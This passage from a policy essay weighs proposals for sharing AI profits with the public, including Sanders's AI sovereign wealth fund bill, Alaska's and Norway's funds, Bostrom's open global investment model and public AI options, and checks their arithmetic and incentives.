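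Alaska comes closer to a permanent scheme. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no overall effect on employment, although more people worked part-time. But the payments have depended on politics. Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half to help balance the budget, and politicians have fought over its size almost every year since.

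### Public stakes in AI companies

If the public owned part of the AI companies, payments could grow with the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for this in June 2026. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out how it would work:

1. AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would hand over 50% of their equity, once. New companies would do so when they reached that size.
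2. Companies that also had other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.
3. A commission of seven would manage the shares and vote with them. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party.
4. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly in cash and partly for purposes such as healthcare, education and housing.

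*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates a first payment of more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per US resident. But a half stake is worth $7 trillion only if the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Half of a single company worth $1.4 trillion, paying 4% a year, would yield $28 billion, or about $82 per resident. At the same rate, the fund would need about $103 trillion to give every resident $1,000 a month.

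Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash for the payments. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The fund may therefore be unable to provide both large payments and lasting control. The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, so would the payments.

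El-Sayed supports the bill but wants more public control. His platform would give publicly appointed or elected directors a majority on the board of every frontier developer, and would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up controlling interests in frontier AI. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* describes the difference as public governance in addition to public ownership. El-Sayed cites Norway's board seats at the energy company Equinor as a precedent, but Norway is more cautious than this suggests. It owns two-thirds of Equinor and votes as a shareholder, but keeps ministers and civil servants off the board.

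The companies have endorsed milder versions. The bill's summary quotes an OpenAI proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and an Anthropic proposal for national funds "with stakes in AI". Fortune reported that Altman met Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in OpenAI. The companies could benefit too, because a fund that bought shares would bring them capital, and voters who own shares may be less willing to support strict rules.

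### Why the public might deserve a share

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the wealth AI generates must benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, finds that this kind of argument works best for identifiable creators. A developer could pay an artist for a licence to use their pictures without changing who owns the company. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries shows that such payments are practical. Even Nozick would approve of this payment, as compensation for unjust taking.

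The argument is harder to apply to the traces that everyone leaves online. One person's data is worth almost nothing by itself, as Furendal points out, and many people agreed to terms of use long before most people had heard of training data. Users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, for example, did not learn that they had signed over their answers until the site sold access to AI developers. This could justify a collective payment, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 50%. If all of humanity contributed, Americans have no special claim. Dividing the first $350 billion among everyone on Earth would give each person about $43.

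Furendal thinks the strongest reason for collective ownership is the danger that private owners will gain enough economic and political power to threaten democracy. That seems right, so the public should ask for votes as well as a stake. A stake alone would compensate people for lost income but leave the owners' power intact. Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. A large company may have millions of shareholders while its managers make the decisions, and in an undemocratic state public ownership can give a small elite control of everything.

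### What Alaska and Norway can teach

Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Norway's held roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, but it pays no individual dividend. Instead, the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which covers around a quarter of its budget.

Both funds began with oil that already belonged to the public, so neither had to take shares from private owners. They also spread their money over many industries. Norway's fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so a collapse in one industry cannot ruin it. Sanders's fund would hold shares in a single industry, at least at first. If AI made banks, hospitals and shops much more profitable but competition kept developers' profits low, a broad fund would collect part of the gains and his would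 mostly miss them. A government could follow Norway more closely by taxing AI profits and buying shares across the whole economy, though it would then have fewer votes in the companies that train the models.

### Bostrom's plan for wide shareholding

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to spread ownership without taking it from anyone. One or more private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares. Some shares could carry 10 or 1,000 times as many votes as others, so profits could be spread more widely than control. One country might hold at most 20%. In return, governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Bostrom expects powerful investors in many countries to defend these promises, and expects rivals to have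 less reason to race if they already own part of the winner.

Bostrom compares his plan with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of people share ownership equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient for the US project would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure his plan is less unequal.

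The comparison is fair within its limits, but it would not satisfy Rawls, because the poorest people own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them, but the shares are expensive because investors already expect large gains. Voters would also give up a lot in advance under his promise not to impose punitive taxes, which would rule out Sanders's bill and might prevent a future legislature from taxing AI more heavily if the gains turned out to be enormous.

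### Publicly owned AI

A government could also share AI's benefits by offering everyone a reliable model at a fixed, reasonable price, alongside private ones. Furendal calls this a public option. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are open to anyone.

The American effort is more modest. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes a bipartisan bill that would make permanent a national programme offering researchers and students computing power, data and access to models. A pilot has survived a change of president, but Congress has not passed the bill. Taxpayers pay for all such projects, and matching the frontier developers would cost billions of dollars a year. A public model a year or two behind theirs could still serve schools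 and courts well, and would give people an alternative if a private supplier raised its prices. It would not replace a lost salary, and it would need protection from politicians who wanted it to favour their views.

### Investment and capital flight

Taking half of every successful company would discourage people from starting one. Suppose investors can put $100 million into an AI start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of making their stake worth $1.5 billion and will otherwise fail. On average the stake is worth $150 million, so they invest. If they had to give up half of that stake when the company succeeded, the average would fall to $75 million and they would not invest. A start-up approaching $200 million in sales would also have a strong reason to stop growing.

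High taxes need not reduce investment if the state shares the costs as well as the profits. Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits but lets them deduct what they invest and refunds part of their losses, and they keep drilling. A public fund that bought new shares at the market price would share the risk in the same way, but it would need a lot of money. People who want slower AI development may not mind less investment, though a tax that discouraged investment would affect useful and dangerous AI alike.

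Unlike Norway's oil, a company's engineers and head office can also move abroad. Sanders's bill would still tax companies that moved if they were managed from the United States or kept most of the same shareholders. It would do less to stop investors from founding the next company elsewhere. A tax on sales to American customers is harder to escape, because a foreign developer would owe it too. The 90-day deadline for splitting companies looks unrealistic, since the telephone company AT&T needed two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982. Owners would probably also argue in court that the government was taking their property without compensation.

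### A government that profits from AI

A state that depends on AI profits has a reason to protect them. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which broadly supports the bill, warns that taxpayers would own "a profitable, but toxic, asset", tied to unpopular data centres and lost jobs. If a pause in development halved the companies' value, many voters would notice, because a family of four would lose about $2,000 a year.

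This has happened with tobacco. In 1998 cigarette makers agreed to pay American states billions of dollars a year for the cost of treating smokers. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, more than 30 states supported the company's request to reduce it because they feared losing their payments. Norway had a similar problem in November 2025, when parliament suspended its fund's ethical exclusions while the rules were under review. The government worried that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in large technology companies.

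Sanders's commission would face this conflict because it would have to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency. A separate regulator with no interest in the fund's returns would help, as would spreading the fund's investments across many industries. Neither would remove voters' own interest in a larger dividend. Taxes create the same conflict, but a government that relies on many kinds of tax has less to lose from restraining one industry.

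### Countries without AI companies

None of the American bills would pay anything to a Kenyan translator who loses work to an American model. Her government can tax foreign companies' sales in Kenya, and already charges foreign digital businesses an effective rate of about 3%. But a small country has little leverage if a powerful one objects. Even Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Richer countries could instead share part of their AI tax revenue, or agree on rules that let each country tax the profits made from its own customers. Cheap or open models would also help by giving Kenyan clinics and schools services they could not afford before, though the translator might still be out of work.

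Rawls applied his principle within a single society and thought that countries owed each other more limited assistance. Other philosophers, such as Charles Beitz, have extended it to everyone. Leaving foreigners out can reverse the result of the Kaldor–Hicks test, because a technology may benefit the country that sells it while the rest of the world loses more than that country gains.

### Where the standards agree

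All five standards condemn gains from theft or fraud, so developers that took protected work unlawfully owe its owners compensation, whatever else a government decides. None supports officials granting a monopoly to a favoured company, unless it would make AI safer or much cheaper. All except Nozick's permit a tax on AI profits to help displaced workers, and the evidence for wage insurance makes it a sensible place to start. Rules that politicians cannot easily change would protect such payments. This protection matters most to people worried about domination, and Alaska's experience suggests that an ordinary statute is not enough to provide it.

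The standards differ on who should come first. In the example, full compensation would return each office worker to $50,000, while a cleaner on $20,000 would gain only $300 from lower prices. Someone who thinks people should not lose what they had would accept that, but Rawls would want to help the cleaner first. The standards also differ on whether money is enough. Paying an office worker her old salary would meet the compensation standard, but she could no longer put pressure on anyone by striking. If AI replaced most workers, people who object to domination would want those workers to have votes in the companies or firm legal rights over the fund, as well as the cash.
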